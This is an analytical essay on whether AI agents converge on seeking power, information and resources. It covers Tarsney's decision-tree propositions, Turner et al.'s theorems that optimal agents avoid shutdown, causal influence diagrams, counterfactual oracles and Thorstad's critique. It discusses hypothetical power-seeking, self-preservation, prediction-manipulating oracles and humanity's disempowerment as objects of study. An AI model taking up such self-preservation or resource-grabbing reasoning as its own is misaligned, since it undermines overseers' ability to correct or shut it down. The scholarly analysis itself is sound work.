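Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy is a plan for all the choice nodes, and it may include choosing at random. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. The set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ contains every lottery that some strategy produces in tree $t$.

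With three outcomes A, B and C, a lottery consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, such as (½, ½, 0). Each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the lotteries that give A, B or C for certain. If an agent can get two lotteries, it can also get any lottery on the straight line between them by choosing at random between the strategies that produce them. The set of available lotteries therefore has no dents or holes.

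The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer does not know how much it values each outcome. Tarsney models this ignorance by treating the agent's utility function as a random draw, and assumes only three things about the draw. It does not favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of A and B gives an equally likely function. It gives every region of possible utility functions, however small, some probability. And it almost never yields an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals.

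He calls a ranking of decision trees *weakly* convergent if an agent choosing between any two of them is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every random draw with the three properties.

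### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney's simplest definition of power is inclusion. Tree $t_i$ gives more power than tree $t_j$ if it offers every lottery that $t_j$ offers and at least one more:

$$t_i \succ_{p1} t_j \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathcal{L}(t_j)\subset\mathcal{L}(t_i).$$

This ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 1). Suppose one tree leads only to A and another lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second tree. An agent that prefers A can get it from either tree, so it picks one at random. If ties between A and B never occur, half of all agents prefer B, and 75% of agents take the second tree.

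The general proof has the same two parts. No agent can do worse with the larger set, because that set contains everything in the smaller one. To show that some agents do better, Tarsney takes a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the smaller set has no dents, a straight line in the triangle can separate it from the extra lottery, and some utility function rises across that line toward the extra lottery. An agent with that utility function strictly prefers the extra lottery to anything in the smaller set. Agents with slightly different utilities do too, and the random draw gives this group a positive probability.

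A more demanding definition uses interiority. A lottery is in the interior of a set if the set also contains every lottery close enough to it. Under this definition, tree $t_i$ gives more power than tree $t_j$ if all of $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ is in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$, so that the agent's options grow in every direction.

In Proposition 2, Tarsney states that this ranking is absolutely convergent. The proof starts from the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. This lottery is in the interior of the larger set, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving that set. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others therefore does strictly better with the larger set.

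The two definitions also differ in which agents would take a risk to gain power. Suppose getting the more powerful position carries a small chance of something the agent dislikes. Under interiority, every agent with any preferences will accept the risk if it is small enough. Under inclusion, some agents will, but an agent whose favourite lottery is already available will not.

### Information and Good's theorem

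Tarsney applies inclusion to information by supposing that an agent can learn the answer to a question for free before it acts. The agent can still ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, which gives the same lottery as before when averaged over the possible answers. Free information therefore never removes a lottery from the set available to the agent, and it may add some.

He relates this argument to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the utility of learning to a particular agent. The value of information is how much better an agent does on average by choosing the best action for each answer instead of one action for all answers. An agent that hears the answer first could still choose the same action every time, so it cannot do worse on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners of the theorem, an unpublished note by Frank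 Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Information can enlarge the set of lotteries. For example, an agent may make one of two bets on a hidden fair coin. The first gives A if the coin shows heads and B if it shows tails, and the second gives the reverse. If the agent cannot see the coin, both bets give the lottery (½, ½, 0), so $\mathcal{L}$ is a single point. If it looks first, it can choose whichever bet will give A, or whichever will give B. By mixing these strategies it can get any lottery of the form $(p, 1-p, 0)$, so $\mathcal{L}$ becomes the whole side of the triangle between A and B.

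Looking gives the agent a set of options that includes the old set but does not contain it in its interior, because the agent still cannot move even slightly towards C. An agent that values only A raises its expected utility from ½ to 1 by looking. An agent that values A and B equally gains nothing, and neither does one that values only C.

The limits of Good's theorem also apply to Tarsney's argument. The theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that learning does not change how well its actions work. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the conclusion that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as an agent that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60%.

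The theorem can also fail when someone else predicts the agent's behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a perfectly accurate predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if and only if it foresaw that the agent would hand one back today. The agent can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

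If the agent learns the prediction, it has no reason to hand one paperclip back, because its choice is no longer evidence of what was predicted. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing, so it ends with 0. If the agent gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and treats its choice as evidence of the prediction, it will hand one back. The predictor will therefore have given it 100, and it ends with 9. Because 9 is more than 0, the agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. An agent that could bind itself to a plan would keep the 90, hand one back whatever it learned, and end with 99.

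Tarsney's framework excludes this case because the probabilities at his chance nodes do not depend on what the agent will do later. The exclusion matters for AI systems whose developers can test copies of them and predict their choices.

### Resources and interiority

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's power in the stronger sense of interiority. Suppose a wheel gives outcome A, B or C with probability ⅓ each, and the agent then acquires money that lets it move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. The available lotteries now form a small hexagon with the original lottery inside it. An agent with utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for A, B and C can raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. Any other agent can also gain, unless it values all three outcomes equally.

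Tarsney calls the link between resources and power "a bit more tenuous" than the link between information and power, because it assumes that resources help with any end. If the money could buy a better chance of A or B but had no effect on C, it would add lotteries in only some directions, which would be inclusion without interiority, as with the coin. The assumption also fails when some outcomes are about the resources themselves. For example, a fortune may hinder an agent that wants to live simply.

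Information can also expand an agent's options in every direction. Suppose three closed boxes contain A, B and C in a random order, and the agent may choose one. Choosing blind gives each outcome a probability of ⅓. If the agent can look inside them all first, it can secure any of the three, and its set of lotteries becomes the whole triangle. Information alone then gives the agent what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

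The view is partly right, since knowledge can be as useful as equipment, and for the same reason. How much either one adds depends on what the agent can already do. The agent with the boxes, for example, could take any outcome and only needed to know where to find the one it wanted.

### Power as the average ability to achieve goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as an average over goals. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Power is then

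$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, over which the agent has no control, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay in its current state or move to one other and stay there, its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

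Their theorems are about which actions are best for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to either of two, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Four of the six arrangements put the highest reward on the right, so going right is best for most of them. In general, if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many arrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

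A version of the result for agents that maximise average reward over the long run applies to shutdown. In Pac-Man, an agent about to meet a ghost can die and stay in one "game over" state, or avoid the ghost and reach thousands of other states. For most reward functions, it does better by staying alive. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extends the results from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures.

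"Most" refers to a count of arrangements, so it is weak evidence about the reward functions designers will write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Resources do not appear in these theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but Thorstad notes that they do so "without extended argument". An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does include resources, but it assumes particular rules for how an agent obtains and spends them.

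Information does not appear in the main results either, because an optimal policy is already the best one for its environment. But in an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn, starting at a fork where the left path leads to two final states and the right path leads to three. Two of the three are almost impossible to find by trial and error, because each requires one exact action out of an enormous number.

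If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets ½ on average. The average rises to ¾ once it can reach the three easy states, and to ⅚ once it can reach all five. Learning makes the agent more powerful even though it has acquired no equipment and the environment hasn't changed. The better path also changes from the left to the right once the agent learns to reach the hidden states.

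### Whether the claim is trivial

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then having more of it is useful by definition. Birthday candles that one could have without giving anything up are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. Definitions based on having more options avoid this problem, but Gallow doubts that more options are always better, because choosing among them takes more effort and having them may provoke resentment from people with fewer.

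Tarsney replies that his first two propositions are elementary but not empty. His definitions do not depend on the agent's own ends, unlike the one Gallow criticises. The propositions also imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, which does not follow from power being useful when gaining it requires neither. They also cover more specific aims, such as survival. A surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds options and normally removes none.

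The reply succeeds against the charge of triviality, but the argument still depends on showing that real information and resources enlarge the set of lotteries. Tarsney accepts that real options rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which remains informative even though information is almost never free.

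Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what an agent will pursue, but he stresses what the agent would have to give up to get it. He is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, for example, because it would take time that he values more than the money. A very capable agent might find wealth easier to obtain, but Gallow points out that how much an agent gives up by pursuing something depends on what the agent wants, which the observer does not know.

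More fundamentally, Tarsney and Gallow disagree about what counts as an outcome. Tarsney treats looking at the coin and getting A as the same outcome as getting A without looking. Gallow thinks the agent may care about the difference. If these are separate outcomes, an agent that looks can no longer get exactly what it could have had without looking, so inclusion fails.

This weakens the case for information but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent assigns independent random utilities between 0 and 1 to four outcomes: A after looking, B after looking, A without looking and B without looking. It gets the better of the first two if it looks, and an even chance of each of the last two if it doesn't. It prefers to look with probability 17/24, or about 71%. If it assigned independent random utilities to A and B alone, which is how Tarsney counts outcomes, it would prefer to look with probability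 1.

Gallow finds a similar general tendency towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards acquiring resources. Tarsney agrees that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have preferences about their own actions. He still expects weaker forms of convergence to hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

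### Whether one form of power leads to another

Even if information and resources both increase power, wanting one need not lead an agent to want the other. In the earlier example, one of two boxes holds £10. If both boxes are locked and the agent has one single-use key, its expected winnings are £5. A second key would raise them to £10, and so would learning which box holds the money. But once the agent knows which box to open, a second key is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to acquire that resource.

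In other cases, information makes a resource more valuable. Suppose the £10 is in one of ten boxes and the agent has no key. A single-use key would be worth £1 to an agent that has to guess the box, and £10 to an agent that knows where the money is. Keys and knowledge increase power in both examples, so an observer can't use that fact to predict whether an agent that learns more will want more resources.

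An agent may also have to choose between information and resources, for instance when a test costs money. Inclusion cannot rank the two resulting positions when each offers something the other lacks. Tarsney therefore tries a broader definition that disregards which outcomes are available. On this definition, a choice among C, D and E gives more power than a choice between A and B. A random agent is at least as likely to take the option with more power as the one with less. If there are no ties, it will choose the group of three 60% of the time, because its favourite is equally likely to be any of the five outcomes. If looking at a file leads to the choice between A and B, and buying a machine leads to the choice among C, D and E, the pursuit of power favours buying the machine.

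The broader definition still leaves many options unranked, and Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition can avoid this. No complete ranking of decision trees is even weakly convergent if its strict preferences are to be strictly convergent. His proof uses two options. With three outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to ⅗ and leaves the others at ⅕ each. Their expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is satisfied:

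| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

To predict whether an agent will acquire information or resources, an observer has to know more about its goals than that it wants power. Suppose an agent can afford either a medical test, which would let it rule out one outcome, or equipment, which would raise the chance of another. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable would want the test if it protects against the bad one, while an agent that cares about only one outcome would want the equipment if it makes that outcome more likely.

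Tarsney thinks that power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, because almost any other position would then give it less power. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and can close off attractive options, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from someone else. For example, if everyone at a table would accept whatever pizza any one of them chose, each person has absolute power over the order.

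Calling both information and resources "power" also obscures a difference between them. Two agents can use the same fact at once but cannot both burn the same fuel. Competition over resources is therefore more direct, and an agent that gains power by reading a public database need not leave anyone else with less. There are exceptions, since an agent can use a stolen password to take something from its owner.

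These results also concern agents whose goals an observer does not know. If the observer knows that an agent's final goal is to find out how a coin landed, the agent's utilities can no longer be treated as a random draw. The agent will look at the coin even if the answer affects no other decision, so Good's theorem is not needed to explain why. If one free look is certain to show how the coin landed, the agent already expects the best outcome it can imagine, and neither money nor absolute power would improve its prospects.

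Proposition 2 covers curious agents, since it holds for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. But it applies only if the resources would expand the agent's options in every direction, including towards the knowledge it wants. A telescope could be essential for learning what orbits a distant star, for example, but would do little to help an agent find out whether a conjecture in number theory is true.

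## The view that wanting to know does not imply wanting to control

A person who checks a tide table wants to know when the water will rise but does not plan to change the tide. Cases like this suggest that information and control are more separate than they seem when both are called power. Learning a fact and changing it can each help an agent, but the agent may have a reason to learn it without having a reason, or the means, to change it.

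The strongest case for this view comes from causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's decision problem as a network of causes and effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show how to use such a diagram to test what an agent could gain by observing a variable and what it could gain by controlling one. The two tests sometimes give different results, which refutes the claim that wanting to know always implies wanting to control.

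### How the diagrams work

A diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent quantities it tries to maximize, and chance nodes represent any other relevant variables, such as the weather. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the variable the arrow comes from before it chooses. The diagram shows only which variables affect which, so calculating numerical results requires adding probabilities and payoffs.

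Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.3. Going without it yields a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet. Carrying it yields 8 in any weather, rather than 10, because it is a nuisance. The diagram has a decision node for the umbrella, a chance node for the weather and a utility node for comfort, with arrows from the first two nodes to the third.

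The **value of information** in a diagram is how much the agent's best expected utility rises when an arrow is added from the variable to the decision. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent carries it and gets 8. With a perfect forecast, the agent carries it only on wet days, which raises its expected utility to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the information is worth 1.4.

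A variable passes the graphical test for value of information if it is not an effect of the decision and if it provides information, beyond what the agent already observes, about some utility that the decision can influence. Information can pass along an arrow in either direction, since wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is a reason to expect wet ground. It usually does not pass through a variable the agent has already observed. Everitt and colleagues give the example of software that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker to judge how active the person is. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count has no value to the software, because it adds no information to the step count.

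Common effects work the other way round. Observing one makes causes that were independent informative about each other. A burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm, and normally learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. But once the alarm is ringing, learning that there has been an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

The **value of control** of a variable is the rise in the agent's best expected utility if it could also decide how that variable behaves. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $U$ its total utility, and $c$ any change to the way variable $X$ depends on its causes. Then

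$$\mathrm{VoC}(X)=\max_{\pi,\,c}\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi,c]-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi].$$

Everitt and colleagues cite an older definition of the value of control as the most one should pay a wizard to control the variable. A wizard who kept every day dry would raise the agent's utility from 8 to 10, so control of the weather is worth 2. Influence, unlike information, travels only in the direction of the arrows, so the graphical test is whether one can follow them forward from the variable to a utility node after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that are of no use to it.

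By this measure, the umbrella carrier would gain even more from controlling the weather than from knowing it, although it cannot control the weather. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that the 2019 definitions count events an agent has no way to bring about. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair, but these gains reveal little about what either will do.

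Carey and colleagues therefore define a narrower incentive, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an **instrumental control incentive**. An agent has one over a variable if its decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $o$ that the agent could find itself in and some alternative decision $d$ for which

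$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. In the umbrella diagram, no arrow leads from the umbrella to the weather, so the weather would be the same whatever the agent decided. Therefore $U_{X_d}=U$ for every $d$, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the weather. Finding out what the weather will be would still raise the agent's expected utility by 1.4.

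Information about something can be useful to a system even when the system could control that thing but would gain nothing by doing so. In another version of the fitness example, some kinds of exercise leave a person with dirty gym clothes. Seeing the clothes would help the software estimate how active the person has been, especially if the person takes the tracker off at the gym. But dirtying the clothes by other means would make nobody fitter, so control over them would be worthless. Conversely, if the software already has complete information about how the tracker works, learning about the tracker's designer adds nothing, but control over the designer's skill would be useful because a more skilful designer would have built a better tracker.

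### When the forecast costs money

In the umbrella example, the agent gets its forecast for free. Now suppose a company sells the forecast to subscribers for a fee worth 1 on the same utility scale. The diagram must then include a decision about whether to subscribe, which determines whether the agent has access. The report the agent reads depends on the weather and on access, and is accurate if the agent has access and blank otherwise. The fee adds a second source of utility, worth −1 if the agent subscribes and 0 if it doesn't.

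The tests above apply only to problems with one decision, and this problem has two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe two ways round this: assume a fixed rule for every decision except one, or treat the whole plan as a single decision. The first works here because the best rule for the umbrella is the same with or without a subscription. The agent should carry the umbrella unless the report predicts a dry day.

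With that rule in place, subscribing is worth 9.4 − 1 = 8.4 and not subscribing is worth 8, so the agent should pay, as it should at any fee below 1.4. It also has an instrumental control incentive over its own access. To check this, suppose the agent pays the fee but gets the access of someone who did not. It reads a blank report, carries the umbrella every day and ends up with 8 − 1 = 7 instead of 8.4. In the same check on the weather, there is still no difference, because paying for a forecast does not change the weather.

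So wanting to know can give an agent a reason to spend money and to influence the route by which information reaches it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish this kind of influence from direct control by asking whether the path from a variable to utility goes through the decision. Access improves comfort only by improving the choice about the umbrella, so the agent would intervene on it *to obtain information*. A path that bypasses the decision, like the arrow from weather to comfort, gives a reason for *direct control*. In the fitness example, upgrading the tracker's firmware is an intervention for information and getting the person to exercise more is direct control, though one intervention can serve both purposes.

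The two purposes call for different treatment of the thing controlled. Suppose the forecast is right only 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. An agent that follows it gets about 9.02 on average, so raising its accuracy to 100% would be worth another 0.38. Forcing it to predict a dry day every time would make it useless, and the agent would go back to carrying the umbrella and getting 8. An agent that intervenes for information wants the forecast to match the weather and has no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

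The link to resources is weaker still. Subscribing leaves the agent with less money. An agent with no money would have a reason to earn the fee if the work was not too unpleasant, and that would be a small form of resource acquisition. But a second subscription to the same perfect forecast would give it no new information, and the agent could gain at most 1.4 from knowing whether it will rain, however rich it became.

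### When information is the goal

In the umbrella example, information is a means to staying comfortable. The diagrams can also represent an agent that values knowledge for its own sake, and in that case the result depends on exactly what the agent values.

Suppose an agent's goal is to learn which way up a coin has already landed. Its decision about where to look affects what it sees, which affects its beliefs, which determine its utility. The coin also affects what the agent sees, but the agent's decision doesn't affect the coin. The agent therefore has instrumental control incentives over its observations and beliefs, but not over the coin. A purely curious agent can leave the thing it is curious about alone, even though it might go to some trouble to observe it.

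The incentives are different for an agent that is rewarded for being *right*. Everitt and colleagues analyse a question-answering system whose only goal is to give correct answers. People act on the answers, so an answer can affect the state of the world and, through it, the system's reward. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world so that its answers come true.

For example, suppose a company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt within a week, but the chance rises to 90% if a respected system predicts bankruptcy and investors read the prediction. Predicting survival would be right 60% of the time, and predicting bankruptcy would be right 90% of the time. A system whose only goal is accuracy will predict bankruptcy, and may bankrupt the company by doing so.

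Everitt and colleagues examine the *counterfactual oracle*, a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. For each question, the designers toss a biased coin. If it lands one way, people read the answer and the system's reward is 0 whatever happens. If it lands the other way, nobody reads the answer, and a machine checks it against the outcome at the end of the week. The system can earn a reward only when its answer goes unread, so it has an incentive to influence the world only when it lacks the ability to do so. An unread prediction cannot frighten investors, so the system now does best to predict survival, which is right 60% of the time.

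Wanting to know something can give an agent a reason to control it if it has not happened yet. An agent that wants to be certain by Friday whether a company will fail could study the company's accounts, or it could remove the uncertainty by making the company fail. So when information is a final goal, wanting to know is securely separate from wanting to control if the unknown is beyond the agent's influence, as past events and the laws of physics are, but much less so if it is an event the agent could help bring about.

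### How far the diagrams can settle the matter

The separation is a real result, but the tests are weakest for a common kind of exploration, which is acting in order to see what happens. They cover single decisions, and they define value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. The second restriction is unavoidable, since an agent cannot see the result of a choice before making it. But someone who presses an unfamiliar button to find out which lamp it lights is learning from an effect of their own decision. To represent the benefit of doing so, the diagram needs at least one later decision that can use what they learned.

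*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) removes part of this limit. It proves that a test Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000 works for agents that make several decisions. If the test does not rule out a variable in the environment, some assignment of probabilities and payoffs makes that variable worth knowing. The proof requires the agent to retain enough of what it knew at earlier decisions. The result covers only the value of information, so it can't be used to determine what such an agent would want to control.

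The two workarounds for the subscription also have drawbacks. Treating a whole plan as one decision makes it impossible to say which choice an incentive belongs to. Fixing the other decisions assumes that they would stay the same when the agent's information or control changes, which is often false. For example, an opponent who discovers that the agent has more information may play more cautiously, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that extra information can lower expected utility when several agents interact.

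They also describe a learning system in two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor tries to get a good score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Under the single-agent definition, the actor has no instrumental control incentive over the state of the world. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because training keeps adjusting the critic's scores to match what the actions achieve. A diagram of one part of a system can therefore miss an incentive that arises from the parts together.

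A diagram also shows only which incentives are possible, not how strong they are. If the umbrella were no nuisance and yielded 10 in any weather, the diagram would look the same, but the forecast would be worthless. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can overestimate incentives for this reason. They think the problem may be minor because, by a related theorem, two variables joined by an open path are statistically dependent under almost all probability distributions. An incentive that exists may still be tiny.

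This limit weakens arguments that an agent wants control more than arguments that it does not. An incentive may or may not exist when a path is present, but no choice of probabilities and payoffs can create one without a path. The claim that wanting to know does not imply wanting to control needs only cases where a path is missing, so it does not depend on those values.

This argument depends on the path being missing from the world as well as from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues mention that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make the machine run arbitrary code, a possibility no sensible diagram of the game would include. A poker player's diagram may have no arrow from an opponent's cards to the player's decision, but a player who would gain from seeing the cards may find a way to peek. A designer can rely less on a missing arrow as the agent becomes more capable.

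Even when an agent gains a new way to influence something it wanted to know about, its incentive to control that thing need not come from wanting to know. Suppose the umbrella carrier acquires aircraft that can keep the rain away. It now has an instrumental control incentive over the weather, and if flying the aircraft doesn't reduce its utility, it can secure a utility of 10. A forecast is then worthless to it, because it already knows that the day will be dry. Its incentive to control the weather comes from the preference for dry weather that it already had.

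### Three claims about an explorer

The diagrams help make more precise the three claims that Thorstad separates in the convergence thesis. He calls them *Goal Realization* (something would help with many goals), *Goal Pursuit* (many agents would pursue it) and *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* (they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently).

Suppose an agent's goal is to map the seabed, and it has one survey boat. More boats would let it map more, so Goal Realization is true of this agent and boats. In the terms of the diagrams, the number of boats has a positive value of control. This would hold even if the agent had no way to get another boat.

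For Goal Pursuit, the agent's decisions must also be able to affect how many boats it has, which the test for an instrumental control incentive checks. The gain from another boat must outweigh the price of chartering it and anything else the agent would give up. If the agent also cares about leaving boats for people who fish, it may settle for the one it has. A graph doesn't show the price or how strongly the agent cares about leaving boats for others.

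According to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, this agent would take so many boats, shipyards and fuel supplies that people could never recover control of their future. The argument so far does not support that. The umbrella carrier is a counterexample even to a much milder claim, since one subscription gives it all the information about rain that money can buy. The mapper has more to learn, but the seabed is finite, and an extra boat is worth less when there is less left to survey.

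Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses the term "premise shifting" for arguments that establish one claim and then rely on another. He is discussing mathematical theorems about power, but the mistake is at least as easy to make about exploration. For example, someone might observe that scientists with bigger budgets learn more, which is Goal Realization, and conclude that a sufficiently curious machine would take over the budget, which is at least Goal Pursuit and possibly a stronger claim.

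### The best reply for defenders of convergence

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that convergence is a claim about tendencies, which a single counterexample like the umbrella carrier does not refute. The examples give tidy results because they are small. Each has one question, one or two decisions and an answer that is easy to get. An agent that pursues an ambitious goal over many years makes thousands of decisions and wants to know many things. Learning some of them will require paying fees, getting into restricted places or obtaining instruments, and many of the agent's decisions will affect whether it can do so. A diagram of those decisions would contain many paths that lead through money, access and equipment to utility.

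They can add that Thorstad's bank example depends on his caring about something besides money. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which *Institutional AI* (2026) also uses as an example, cares only about its digits. An agent that cared only about mapping the seabed would likewise have no concern for fishing boats to weigh against mapping another square mile. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with a formal model in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. According to Thorstad's summary, the agent does not mind draining a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and it prefers to do so whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere.

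The reply needs a reason to expect agents like this, and defenders point to the difficulty of training. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In surroundings where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had come to pursue a means of access for its own sake. An agent trained to explore with the help of money or equipment might come to value those things in the same way. It would then gather resources without reasoning that they would help it to learn.

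Thorstad answers that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree, and that a slight misalignment is harmless. A machine that valued people's drinking green tea a little too highly would have a flawed goal but threaten nobody. Catastrophe requires a much worse misalignment. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or it might value its goal in such a way that an achievable amount of success outweighs any weight it gives that harm. He calls the second case "rapid swamping".

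Whether curiosity swamps an agent's other values depends as much on the scope of that curiosity as on how single-minded the agent is. Suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each new bit of information as a gain of 1. If it wants to learn about anything at all and there is always more to learn, it will accept disempowerment in exchange for 1,001 extra bits. If it only wants to resolve a fixed question about which it has 500 bits of uncertainty, it can never expect to gain more than 500, so it will always refuse the trade.

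Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will be as narrow as the key collector, a simple program trained on a simple game. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its refusal is good evidence that language models can recognise a badly stated goal, but weak evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real tools, because a system can describe the right action when asked and then act differently. He makes a stronger point when he says that defenders must argue for extreme misalignment and cannot assume it.

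The reply works against anyone who takes the umbrella example as reassurance about powerful agents in general. It does not show that wanting to know implies wanting to control, because it relies mostly on the agent having an open-ended goal and no other concerns, and neither of those depends on wanting to learn. Only the claim about fees, locked doors and instruments links learning itself to a need for resources, and the strength of that claim depends on how much of the information worth having takes substantial resources to get.

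## The view that large-scale learning requires resources

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites this story to show how obvious the convergence argument seems to some people. The machine would consume the Earth only as a means to its goal, because searching for a proof requires computers, and computers require matter and energy.

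Other kinds of learning also require resources. An agent that wants to see fainter stars needs a larger telescope, and it needs storage and processors for the images. Extra equipment also saves time, since ten microscopes can examine ten samples at once. So wanting to learn a great deal seems to give an agent a reason to gather resources, whether it wants the information for its own sake or as a means to something else.

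An agent that aims to learn also has a reason to protect itself, because it can't learn once it no longer exists. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists then. How much protection helps depends on how much the agent has left to learn. Suppose it reads one bit per step and has a 1% chance of being destroyed before each reading. If it has 1,000 bits to learn, it will read 99 of them on average, and halving the risk raises this to 198. If it has only 10 bits to learn, halving the risk raises the average from 9.5 to 9.7.

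An agent with narrow interests may still want vast resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. An agent that wanted only to understand its home planet might want the same computing power and defences.

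### A universe of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the general argument for acquiring resources into a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken there. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones.

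When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region. The model shows when a powerful agent would interfere with the region where people live despite being indifferent to it.

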